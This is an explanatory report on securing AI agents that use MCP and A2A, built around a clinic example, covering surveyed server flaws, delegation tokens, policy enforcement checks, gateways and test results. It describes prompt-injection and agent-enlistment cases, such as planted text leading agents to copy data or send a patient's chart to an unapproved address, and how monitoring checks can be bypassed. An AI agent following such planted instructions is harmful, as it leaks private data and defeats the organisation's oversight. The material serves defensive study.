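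Only a check on the server's outbound call would have revealed the extra address, and that check was missing. A user who reads the agent's instruction to the tool would see the right recipient, because the server adds the second one afterwards.

### Commands from the wrong sender

OWASP named no incident in its launch material for ASI07, its category for communication between agents. Two other reports are more relevant, but neither involves a forged message between two agents.

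*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. One was against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The company Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for users who had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

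This attack needed no persuasive text. The assistant received a genuine command for a task it was built to do and was wrong only about who had sent it, so a model better at spotting planted instructions would not have helped. Because the sender was an ordinary browser extension, the case concerns communication between an agent and another program rather than between two agents.

The second report, from the security company AppOmni in November 2025, described a problem with the agents in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle internal requests. By default, agents on the same team could find one another and pass on work. A user with few privileges could leave text in a record. When a colleague with more privileges had an agent process that record, the text could lead the agent to enlist a more powerful agent to copy or change data with the colleague's privileges.

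Every message in this chain was authentic, but the system did not check whether the colleague's task called for the second agent. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Customers can require a person's approval for powerful agents or put agents with different duties on separate teams, but they have to choose these settings themselves. AppOmni demonstrated the problem and did not report a victim.

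### How common are these failures?

Several surveys have measured how many MCP servers have flaws, with very different results. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested live servers on the internet. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites Hasan and colleagues' study of open-source servers, and CloudSEK cites a count by BlueRock Security.

| Survey | Servers examined | Result |
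|---|---|---|
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 | 68 reportable vulnerabilities; 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities; 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, meaning harmful text in a tool's description |
| BlueRock Security | More than 7,000 | 36.7% were vulnerable to SSRF |

BlueRock's figure for SSRF alone is five times Hasan and colleagues' figure for all general vulnerabilities. The gap may come partly from which servers each team chose and partly from what each counted as vulnerable. *MCP-38* cites another industry estimate of up to 30% for SSRF. The 68 vulnerabilities in *Exposed by Design* would affect only about one server in six even if each were on a different server. These estimates differ too much to treat any one of them as the true rate.

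A program that scans code can flag a risky pattern that no attacker could exploit. *Same Name, Different Server* used this method to scan 14,353 servers and describes its findings as risk indicators, not verified exploits. Live tests give firmer results but cover fewer servers, and the set of running servers changes quickly. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement.

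The share of servers with a flaw is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because it counts every server equally, however many people use it. In the census, about half of the scanned servers had no stars on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. A flaw in one of those may affect only its developer, while the flaw in mcp-atlassian affected software with millions of downloads.

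None of these surveys counts attacks. Check Point Research, cited by SmarterArticles, reported that detections of planted instructions rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. This suggests attempts are increasing, but a detection may be a false alarm or a failed attempt. Prompt injection caused very few of the harmful incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

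The number of published flaws depends heavily on who is looking for them. CloudSEK counts more than 30 new entries for MCP software in the public vulnerability catalogue in January and February 2026. Mohiuddin found SSRF using a scanner he built to look for it and other flaws. His five fixes show that the flaw occurs in very different organisations, but calculating a rate would also require the number of servers he examined. The four attacks in July show that several teams were studying agents at the time, but attackers may have been no busier than in June.

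Companies have more reason to disclose some flaws than others. Google had to tell users of its toolbox to install a new version, but a company that repairs a server on its own network has no customers to warn and can keep the flaw to itself. Victims may also never notice an attack. Published flaws are therefore a poor guide to the number of successful attacks, which could be close to the few known cases or many times higher.

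Public cases show that SSRF has occurred in at least nine named products and services, and that at least one malicious MCP server reached real users. The public evidence of agents misleading or enlisting one another in deployed products is still mostly demonstrations like AppOmni's. An organisation can learn more about its own risk from its own records. Mohiuddin's draft recommends that servers log each tool call and who made it. With such a log, the clinic could at least find out whether its agents have contacted an address that no task required.

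## How can an agent show who is calling and with whose authority?

A log of the clinic's calls is useful only if it records the right callers. When the records agent opens Maria Lind's chart, the database can log that agent's key, but not the receptionist whose request started the task. A receiver has to verify who is calling and whose authority the caller is using, and no single mechanism establishes both.

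### What each mechanism proves

Most of the mechanisms rely on a pair of matching keys. An agent signs data with its private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, uses such keys to protect a connection. When a browser opens a bank's website, normally only the bank proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both ends do. If the clinic's messaging agent and the insurer's agent use mutual TLS, each can verify which machine or program is at the other end. SPIFFE is an open framework that companies can use to issue these identities to individual programs.

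TLS protects a message only within a single connection. Zhang (2026) points out in *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secured Communication and Limitations of Existing Protocols* that an intermediary that decrypts a message can change it before passing it on. TLS will not reveal the change. At the clinic, the messaging agent is such an intermediary, so the insurer's connection proves that the messaging agent delivered the request, but not that the coordinator asked for it.

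A signed agent card shows who published an agent's description. Without a signature, somebody who replaced the card could redirect calls to another machine or remove a login requirement. According to the documentation of the agent framework AG2, the signature stays with the card, so a client can still check it after storing the card or receiving it through a directory. Before signing, the publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that harmless reformatting does not break the signature.

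The signature can also include the address of the key that verifies it. A client that trusted any such key would accept an impostor's card signed with the impostor's own key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore recommends a trust policy that specifies whose signatures to accept, where to get the keys and how to handle revoked ones.

A signed message shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it, however many agents pass it on. If the coordinator signed the approval request, the insurer could check the signature even though the messaging agent delivered it. But the messaging agent rewords the request, which would invalidate the signature, so it would have to attach the coordinator's original or sign the new wording itself. If it signed the new wording, the insurer would again know only that the request came from the messaging agent.

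An old message still has a valid signature. The single-use number (nonce) and timestamp that OWASP recommends show the receiver that a message is new, but not that the sender still has permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up and later act on an outdated "allow". If the clinic withdrew the records agent's access at noon, such a system could still accept a new request from the agent at 12:05.

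OAuth tokens establish what a caller may do. An authorization server, such as the clinic's login service, issues a token that can specify one recipient (its audience), the permitted actions (its scope) and an expiry time. A token for reading referrals in the chart database would then not work in the payroll system.

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that bearer tokens and fixed API keys therefore do not prove who is calling. It recommends methods such as DPoP, in which the caller also signs each request with a private key tied to the token. A thief who copied the token from a log file could not use it without that key.

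### Authority across two delegations

The receptionist delegates the approval request to the coordinator, which delegates part of it to the records agent. The records agent then calls the chart server, the program in front of the database. At present, each agent uses its own credential, so calls made after the first delegation no longer carry the receptionist's authority.

The simplest fix would be to pass the receptionist's login token along, so that the chart server could identify whose request it was serving. But the records agent could then do everything she can do, including tasks unrelated to charts, and the log would show her as the person who did it. NIST describes this kind of credential sharing as common and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable.

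The alternative is to exchange the token at each delegation. The coordinator presents the receptionist's token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token that is valid only at the records agent and only for Maria Lind's chart. The records agent later exchanges that token for one that is valid at the chart server. The authorization server should refuse any exchange that would add permissions. The contents of the last token might look like this:

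```json
{
  "sub": "receptionist",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  },
  "aud": "chart-server",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "chart",
    "patient_id": "4471",
    "sections": ["referrals", "treatment"]
  }],
  "exp": 1796378700
}
```

The first `sub` is the person whose authority the token carries. The `act` field names the agent acting for her, with the earlier agent nested inside it. `aud` is the only permitted recipient, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. `authorization_details` comes from Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that NIST mentions as a remedy for overly coarse scopes. An ordinary scope such as "read charts" would not identify whose chart the agent may read.

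| | Passing on the full token | Exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| What the records agent can do | Whatever the receptionist can do | Read two sections of one chart |
| Who appears in the chart server's log | The receptionist | The receptionist, the coordinator and the records agent |
| What a thief could do with the token | Act as the receptionist until it expires | Read the same two sections for a few minutes |
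| What the clinic needs | Nothing new | An authorization server with rules for each delegation |

The exchange is safer, but it depends on good rules. The prescription for depression stays in the database because somebody decided that this token should leave out the medication list. If the coordinator's model chooses the sections and the authorization server approves every request, the token will cover whatever the model requested.

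The clinic also has to decide what the receptionist's authority covers. She may have no right to read charts herself, in which case she has no such permission to delegate. The clinic could let the records agent open certain sections for approval requests, but it would then have to make sure she could not use the agent to read other charts.

A token needs to limit access to what the task requires, as well as name the user. In OMNI-LEAK, the experiment with planted text in a company database, the private data leaked because a privileged user was logged in. A token that named both the user and the database agent would have made the record of the leak accurate. Preventing the leak would also have required a token that excluded the private table when the question did not need it.

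### MCP and A2A

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing a client's token on to another service and requires it to use a separate token there. This rules out forwarding the token as a simple repair for that part of the chain, but the new token does not have to name the user. A server could follow the rule and still call the database with its own key that gives access to every chart.

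Authorization is optional in MCP, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The rules apply to connections over the web, while a server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment. The OAuth 2.1 requirement that SC Media reported therefore affects only developers who choose to support authorization. Most of the live servers in *Exposed by Design* lacked OAuth, and the July revision does not require their owners to add it.

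Where developers do use the rules, a client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. Model Context Protocol (2025) already contained the naming rule in June 2025, before the July revision.

The July changes mostly concern the link between clients and authorization servers. One MCP client may deal with many authorization servers, and in a mix-up attack, a dishonest server could trick the client into handing over a login code issued by an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) now requires the client to record which issuer it expects, check it against the issuer named in the reply, and keep each issuer's credentials separate.

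The check has a gap because authorization servers "should" name themselves in their replies but are not required to. A client rejects a reply without a name only if the server had announced that it would include one. According to the maintainers' post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026), a future version will have clients reject replies without a name.

Another rule works against least privilege. When a token lacks a permission, the server can identify the missing one, and the client should then request it along with all the permissions it requested before. This saves the user from repeated logins. But over a long day at the clinic, an agent that started with access to referrals could end up with a token that covers most of the chart, even though each task needed only a small part of it.

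A2A leaves more to the developer. Card signatures are optional, and version 1.0 only recommends that clients verify them. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* also lists better support for declaring that an agent requires mutual TLS. Zhang found in January 2026 that A2A did not require agents to sign the content of messages or encrypt it end to end. The signature checks in version 1.0, released two months later, cover cards but not messages. The clinic and the insurer could agree to sign messages too, but they would have to work out the details themselves.

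### Drafts and official guidance

Zhang's analysis, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), argues that existing protocols assume fairly stable machines and users, whereas a program may create an agent for one task and delete it minutes later. It calls for identities that suit short-lived agents and can record delegation, signatures that protect a task's context across several agents, and intermediaries that can route messages without reading them. It does not specify a protocol to meet these needs.

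Other proposals are closer to what the clinic needs. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, which would pass information about a permission along a chain of people and agents so that each delegation can narrow the permission. It also lists two emerging standards that build on SPIFFE and OAuth, one for identifying programs across several systems and one for using a confirmed identity to get access to another service.

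NIST's own project is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists largely of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and whether a user may see what an agent has combined from several sources. The project will start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the clinic with its records agent, but would not settle how the clinic should deal with an unfamiliar insurer's agent.

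The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the outline of a talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre plans a practical guide with working examples built from commercial products.

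*Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on those comments, argues that most of the problems are old ones. Each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and organisations can do much of this with existing standards. Consumer agents are a harder case because a shop has no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. If a customer gives an agent her password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer.

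The most cautious advice comes from joint guidance by six national cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, led by the Australian Signals Directorate. It describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent gains the same access and can approve payments. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. Medical charts are sensitive, so a clinic that followed this advice would not give its agents access to the chart database, however good their tokens were.

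| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| MCP's authorization rules | Published on 28 July 2026; optional |
| OAuth 2.1, on which those rules build | IETF draft |
| A2A version 1.0 | Published; signing a card is optional |
| Zhang's analysis | IETF draft, expired on 20 July 2026 |
| NIST's concept paper | Draft; comments closed on 2 April 2026 |
| Joint guidance of the six agencies | Published on 1 May 2026; advice, not law |

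### MAGIQ: both sides must agree, and messages run out

A valid token does not limit how many requests an agent can send. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system in which the owners of two agents decide whether the agents may communicate. Each owner sets a list of permitted partners, a maximum number of sessions, a maximum number of messages per session and a time limit.

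A central registry, called the Provider, holds the contact lists. Suppose the clinic's messaging agent wants to contact the insurer's agent. The Provider checks that the clinic permits this contact, that the insurer permits it too, and that the allowed number of sessions has not run out. It then issues a signed authorization, which the messaging agent presents to the insurer's agent. If both agents are honest, the lower limit applies:

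$$Q_{I,R} = \min\{Q_I, Q_R\}$$

Here Q<sub>I</sub> is the message budget of the agent that starts the session, and Q<sub>R</sub> is the budget of the agent that responds. If the clinic allows ten messages and the insurer six, the effective budget is six. The same message limit holds if an attacker controls one of the agents, because the honest agent checks it. In that case, the time limit is the honest agent's own.

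The agents count messages with a hash chain. A hash function turns any input into a short value, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the value to the input. The sender starts with a secret value s<sub>0</sub> and applies the function H repeatedly:

$$s_i = H(s_{i-1}), \quad 1 \le i \le n$$

For a budget of three messages, this gives s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub>. The owner's software signs s<sub>3</sub>, which the receiver gets at the start. The first message reveals s<sub>2</sub>, and the receiver checks that H(s<sub>2</sub>) equals s<sub>3</sub>. The second message reveals s<sub>1</sub> and the third reveals s<sub>0</sub>. The sender then has no value left for a fourth message. The actual system also mixes the session's identifier and the partner's name into each step, so that a dishonest agent cannot reuse a chain elsewhere. An orchestrator can divide one total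 budget among several partners, and its owner has to sign only once for all the chains.

Avizheh and colleagues prove that the protocol is as secure as an idealised system that enforces the contact lists and budgets and keeps messages confidential and unaltered. The proof holds against an attacker who controls the network and has a quantum computer. It assumes that the owners and the authority that certifies their keys are trustworthy, that the Provider follows the protocol, that the clocks agree, and that an attacker takes over agents only before they start communicating. The clinic and the insurer would both have to trust the same Provider, which could learn which organisations their agents contact.

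The paper also claims that anyone can verify which agent wrote a message. This seems too strong for messages after the first. The initiating agent signs the first message, but according to the protocol's steps, the two agents protect later ones with a shared key, so the receiver could alter a message and compute a valid check value for it. An outsider could tell from the hash chain that the sender had used up one message, but not what the message said.

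The experiments compared MAGIQ's time overhead with that of an earlier system, SAGA. Registering an agent with MAGIQ took about 36 seconds on the user's side, but an owner does this only once. Each step in opening a session took less than 5 milliseconds of computation, and each later message took 0.03 milliseconds per agent. For tasks with agents in Europe and Asia and a Provider on the US west coast, MAGIQ's total overhead was 0.176 seconds, against 0.165 seconds for SAGA.

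A user would hardly notice the delay. The paper reports it as less than 0.8% of the time the language models needed in the calendar and email tasks, although its own figures give 0.5% for the calendar task and 1% for the email task. With newer models, which answered faster, the share was between 0.6% and 2.4%.

The budgets limit how often agents talk but don't restrict what they reveal, so an agent allowed six messages could still disclose the whole chart in the first one. A low budget would help more against an agent that floods its partner with resource-intensive requests, or one that keeps asking for a little more information, as the service providers' agents did in the ConVerse experiment.

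### A genuine sender can still be wrong

None of these mechanisms would detect a tainted message, such as the records agent's request to send Maria Lind's chart to a second address, which was prompted by a planted line. The coordinator would know exactly who sent the request, but not whether it is safe to follow.

Strong identity can even make such a request more convincing. In the joint guidance's purchasing-agent example, the logs record the attacker's actions under a trusted agent's name, which delays their discovery.

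Narrow tokens would still reduce the damage, because the records agent would hold two sections of the chart instead of all of it. But the tokens cannot keep those sections inside the clinic. A token protects a service that requires one, and whoever runs the second address will accept the data without it. To stop that message, the clinic has to check its destination before it leaves.

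## How does a policy check on an outbound call work?

The clinic can stop such a message at a policy enforcement point, the component that intercepts an outbound call and allows, changes, holds or blocks it. The component can block the message just by establishing that the clinic never approved the destination address, without working out whether someone misled the agent.

### From call to decision

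Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the data company Redpanda describe the sequence in detail in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026). Their design, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, keeps the check outside the agent's program, where the model cannot alter it. The table applies the sequence to the records agent's request for Maria Lind's chart.

| Step | What the check does | At the clinic |
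|---|---|---|
| 1. Intercept | Stops the call before it reaches the tool | The request reaches the check instead of the chart server |
| 2. Identify | Establishes the caller from information the agent cannot write | The platform that runs the agent attaches the identity "records agent" |
| 3. Translate | Turns the call into a caller, action, resource, fields and destination | Records agent; read; chart 4471; referrals, treatment and medication; chart server |
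| 4. Evaluate | Compares the call with the policy | For this task, the policy permits referrals and treatment |
| 5. Decide | Allows, reduces, holds or denies the call | The check removes "medication" and sends the rest |
| 6. Record | Saves the decision | The log shows the caller, the chart and the removed field |

The calling agent's identity has to come from outside the call because a model writes the call's contents. If agents could state their own identity, a misled records agent could claim to be an agent with wider access.

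A program called a connector translates each tool's calls for the policy check, and the policy can restrict only what the connector includes. If the chart server's connector left out the list of sections, the clinic could allow or deny whole charts but could not withhold just the medication list. The check must deny any call the connector does not cover, unless a separate control handles it.

The check also processes the reply. It can drop records, remove fields and mask text before the model reads the reply, which helps when a tool always returns more than the task needs. But Millstone and colleagues warn that an agent may mistake a shortened result for a complete one. The coordinator might then tell the insurer that Maria Lind takes no medication. A notice that something is missing would prevent this error, but could also reveal that the chart contains something sensitive.

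Two sets of rules apply to each call. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may do, and an agent's developer can only narrow this. For fields and for the number of records, the two policies combine as follows:

$$F = F_S \cap F_A, \qquad n = \min(n_S, n_A)$$

F<sub>S</sub> is the set of fields that the owner permits, F<sub>A</sub> is the set that the agent's own policy permits, and F is the set that the agent receives. The corresponding limits on the number of records are n<sub>S</sub> and n<sub>A</sub>. If the clinic permits referrals, treatment and medication, and the developer's policy permits referrals, treatment and billing, the agent receives only referrals and treatment, the fields on both lists.

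Decisions combine similarly, with a denial overriding a hold and a hold overriding an approval. Each operation can only narrow what is permitted, so a developer's rule can never give an agent more than the owner allowed. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties assuming, among other conditions, that every call passes through the check and that the connectors are accurate.

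When the check denies a call, the agent receives a general error. When it holds a call, the agent learns only that a decision is pending. The check denies a held call if nobody decides in time. An approval covers only that exact call, so the agent cannot change the recipient afterwards.

A record of the check's decisions is most useful after something has gone wrong. In *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, an IETF draft (Michalak, 2026), the check signs a receipt for each decision. It saves the receipt before forwarding an allowed call, so the record exists even if the call then fails. The receipt contains a hash of the call's inputs instead of the inputs themselves, which keeps sensitive details, such as a patient's diagnosis, out of the log. An investigator who had the original inputs could confirm that they match the hash, but the receipt alone would not show what the agent had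 sent.

### Why the check should hold the credentials

The records agent has a key that opens every chart. While the agent holds this key, any code in its program could easily avoid the check by calling the database directly. The clinic can move the key from the agent to the check, which then attaches it only to calls it has allowed. The agent can then reach the database only through the check, and the model cannot leak the key because it has no access to it.

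InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a similar arrangement for agents that manage computer infrastructure. The agents hold no credentials for the systems they manage. They submit requests, and a separate, short-lived program carries out the ones the policy allows.

A narrow credential is still useful behind the check because the policy can't grant more than the credential permits. If someone writes a rule too broadly, a token limited to one chart would prevent the agent from opening any others.

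The second address in the tainted request requires no credential, so the clinic also has to configure its network to block any outbound traffic that doesn't go through the check.

### Four calls with the same tool

The clinic's messaging agent has one tool for writing to other organisations, `send_message`. The policy below applies to that tool and assumes that messages to the insurer use a form with named fields.

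| Rule | Destination | Type of message | What may pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurer's agent | Approval request | Name, policy number, referral | Allow, but remove other fields |
| 2 | Insurer's agent | Answer to a question | Task number, treatment dates | Allow, but remove other fields |
| 3 | Insurer's agent | Attached document | One letter about the treatment | Hold for the receptionist |
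| 4 | Any other address | Any | Nothing | Deny |

The agent then makes four calls.

| What the agent tries to send | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The first and last dates of physiotherapy, to the insurer | 2 | The check allows the call unchanged |
| An approval request with a medication field, to the insurer | 1 | The check removes the medication and sends the rest |
| The physiotherapist's letter, to the insurer | 3 | The check holds the call until the receptionist decides |
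| Maria Lind's full chart, to the second address | 4 | The check denies the call |

All four calls come from the same agent and use the same tool. A policy that listed only permitted tools would have allowed all of them, including the one sending the full chart outside the clinic.

Rule 4 makes the policy an allowlist, which permits named destinations and denies all others. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, because an attacker can always use an address that isn't on it. The check also has to verify where the call actually goes, because a permitted address can redirect the call elsewhere, as in server-side request forgery.

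The form of a call matters as much as its destination. If the messaging agent wrote its requests as free text, the check would have no medication field to remove. It could search the text for drug names but might miss a phrase such as "something for her mood".

### Where to put the check

A company can put the check inside the agent's program, in a proxy (a separate program that runs beside the agent's and relays its calls), or in a gateway that many agents share.

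| Position | What it can see | Calls that might not pass through it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | The conversation, earlier calls and the next call's inputs | Calls from code that the developer did not connect to the check |
| Beside it, as a proxy | Requests and replies on the routes it covers | Shell commands, direct connections and a tool's own onward calls |
| At a shared gateway | Callers, destinations and, if it can decrypt them, the contents of calls from many agents | Actions within one program, and traffic that the network does not send through the gateway |

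#### Inside the agent's program

A check in this position has the most context. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the chat service Slack, which is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. A proxy that inspected only the Slack message could not link it to the confidential document.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, part of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, defines eight points at which an agent's program can consult a policy, including before and after each tool call. The policy can allow the action, warn about it, deny it or escalate it. In Microsoft's sample, a policy stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company. The same policy file works in programs written in different languages, so a security team would not have to rewrite the rule for each language.

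The agent's program still has to carry out the verdict. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes that program as the enforcement point and the policy software as the decision point. The policy software stores nothing between decisions and uses only the information the program supplies. If a developer forgot to make the program report that the agent had read a confidential document, the policy could approve the Slack message.

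The toolkit has a separate component for messages between agents. Microsoft's *A2A Conversation Policy & Feedback Loop Prevention* shows how to install it in the server that receives an A2A request. The component checks which skill the sender is requesting, searches the message for forbidden phrases, and limits how many requests each sender can make (30 a minute in the example). It also keeps a log and can end a conversation in which agents keep repeating a failed request.

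At the clinic, this component could protect the records agent from improper requests by the coordinator, but it would not control what the messaging agent sends to the insurer. The sample policy also has no rule about fields, so a request to use an approved lookup skill could pass whether it was for two dates or a whole chart.

The sample requires a minimum trust score of 300 out of 1,000, but in the tutorial's tests the request itself contains this score. Unless other software verifies it, a sender could give itself a high score. The clinic would need to combine the component with an identity check that the sender cannot influence.

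The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP took over in September 2026, has the same initials as Microsoft's specification but is a different project. The standard's launch announcement from May describes hooks, points at which an agent's program pauses for a verdict from a separate Guardian Agent. The Guardian Agent evaluates actions such as calling a tool, storing a memory or delegating work to another agent. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) lists the possible verdicts as permit, deny, modify, ask or defer. Fogel works for Pillar Security, one of the standard's founding contributors.

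One of the main stated aims of OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is to let the same policy work across agent frameworks. It also covers records of what agents did and a live inventory of their components. A company can start with a small mandatory core and add other parts later.

A related, earlier OWASP standard includes an example close to the clinic's case. An A2A message contains a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and insurance number, and the guardian returns a version with the sensitive information masked. Developers may have to wait for this, because the roadmap in a public copy of the Agent Control Standard's code schedules support for A2A clients for version 1, and the power to deny or modify A2A and MCP operations for version 3. The version launched in May was 0.1.0.

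#### Beside the program

A proxy works with any agent whose calls pass through it, whatever framework the developers used. Because the proxy is a separate program, a compromised agent cannot easily switch it off. Millstone and colleagues built their prototype as a proxy for ordinary web requests.

A proxy in front of a tool doesn't inspect what the tool does after receiving a call, so it would have missed the extra recipient that the malicious package postmark-mcp added to each email.

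#### At a shared gateway

Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* describes a gateway that can check outbound calls in "Agent-to-Anywhere" mode. Google's platform gives each agent an identity that the agent does not choose. When the agent makes a call, the gateway first checks whether this identity has permission to contact the destination. It then looks up the destination in a registry of approved tools, servers and agents. If the destination is not registered, the gateway denies the call unless a rule names the destination's address.

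Customers can add rules written in ordinary language, their own authorization software, or filters that scan for private data or planted instructions. The gateway forwards the call only after these checks.

For MCP calls, the gateway reads the tool's name from the body of the request, according to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*. This is safer than trusting the header alone, since Akamai warned that the header and body might not match. The gateway then looks up the tool's labels in the registry, such as whether it only reads data or could destroy it.

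In Google's walk-through, a script creates the registry entry from a list of tools that the MCP server itself provides. A rule that blocks destructive tools would therefore depend on the server labelling them correctly. Someone should review the labels before registration, particularly if another company runs the server.

The gateway also carries A2A traffic, but it reads request details only in MCP traffic. The standard access rules could check the sender and destination of the messaging agent's message to the insurer. To remove a medication field, the clinic would need one of the additional filters or its own software. The gateway covers only agents on two of Google's platforms, so it would not control an agent on the clinic's own computers.

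A gateway has to read content to check it, which conflicts with OWASP's recommendation of end-to-end encryption between agents. If the clinic wants a shared gateway to inspect fields, it has to trust that gateway with patient data. Otherwise, the clinic could check the fields inside the messaging agent's program and have the gateway check only the destination.

In AgentROA, which can work in several positions, the organisation signs an envelope that lists the tools an agent may use. The agent presents the envelope with each call, and the gateway verifies the signature, policy version, session and requested tool. If one agent delegates to another, the second cannot receive more permissions or a higher spending limit than the first.

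Michalak describes four places to put this gateway: in front of particular MCP servers, among the proxies that connect a company's programs, at the network's exit, or in front of one sensitive system such as patient records. A gateway at the exit covers the widest range of calls, including shell commands that contact outside services. One in front of patient records covers only that system, but it applies however an agent got there. The draft allows combinations, so the clinic could put gateways both in front of its patient records and at its network exit.

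Michalak claims that how sophisticated an injected instruction is does not affect the outcome, because the gateway compares the requested tool with a list. This is true of tools outside the list. But the messaging agent is allowed to use `send_message`, and the recipient is only an input to that tool, so the gateway would allow the fourth call in the clinic example. To prevent this, the clinic would have to define a separate permission for each recipient.

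The draft's replay protection also needs work. One envelope is supposed to cover a whole session, but the gateway must reject any pairing of envelope and session identifier that it has seen before. Read literally, this rule would block an agent's second call in a session. The draft was Michalak's individual proposal, not an adopted standard, and the IETF's records list it as expired and archived in October 2026.

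### What the tests measured

The documents for Google's gateway, Microsoft's toolkit, the Agent Control Standard and AgentROA describe features but include no measurements of how well they work. Only Millstone and colleagues report results on blocking. They tested their prototype on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) attempted 71 tasks, with each test repeated three times.

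The researchers compared agents without special rules, agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt, and agents with both the rules and the check. A language model judged the last two outcomes in the table.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
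| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did the permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt made answers more discreet but barely reduced the data that agents received. El Yagoubi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they told agents to protect privacy. The check prevented the exposure because it acted before the model read the data.

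The fall from 57.6% to 0.2% somewhat overstates the average benefit, because some scenarios had more variants than others. When every scenario counts equally, the check reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. A fault in the simulated systems affected 116 runs, but excluding them lowered the estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points.

The results changed little when the attacker was persistent. In 20 of the tasks, another model kept rewording its requests for up to 15 turns. Failures occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs with only the prompt rules, and in 2 of 227 with both the rules and the check.

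Fewer users got what they asked for with the check in place, partly because the policy was supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and none of these counted as completed. Agents with the check completed 90.0% of the five tasks that the policy left unchanged, and 71.7% of the 54 in which it reduced the data or the request. The second figure suggests that removing data makes agents less able to complete tasks, though some of these requests were for things the agent should not have provided.

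Five ordinary tasks are far too few to estimate how often the check would refuse a harmless call. Most of the tasks were designed to trigger the policy, whereas most of a clinic's daily calls might need no change. A trial on the clinic's own traffic would give a better estimate.

The experiment also shows why a check needs to examine fields as well as actions and records. With Sonnet, 46.7% of runs had no failures when rules controlled only which actions and records were available. Also removing fields raised this to 69.4%, and then masking whole fields and restricting changes raised it to 88.6%. Finally, masking sensitive patterns within text raised it to 100% on these tasks.

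Millstone and colleagues did not measure delay. Their check may be fast because it makes no additional calls to a language model, but it still has to inspect each request and reply. InfoQ's article sets a target of less than 100 milliseconds for a policy decision but doesn't report whether its sample system meets it. Millstone and colleagues' prototype stopped calls that needed approval but could not resume them, so the experiment did not test the full process of holding a call, approving it and sending it on.

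The company that built the design also ran the tests, which used simulated systems. Newer models might make fewer mistakes without the check, which would reduce its measured benefit. But the check removes a field regardless of which model requested it, so that part of the protection should still work with newer models.

### Private data in permitted calls

A check can remove a value but leave clues to it. In four of 1,065 trials with the full check, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the agent had never received. It had worked out the address from a visible name and the company's usual format.

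In another trial, the check hid an email field but still let the agent filter records by it, and the agent learned about the hidden addresses from the number of matching records. The clinic would have the same problem if an agent could not read prescriptions but could count the patients with a particular one. Millstone and colleagues suggest less exact counts, minimum group sizes and limits on repeated queries, but did not test them.

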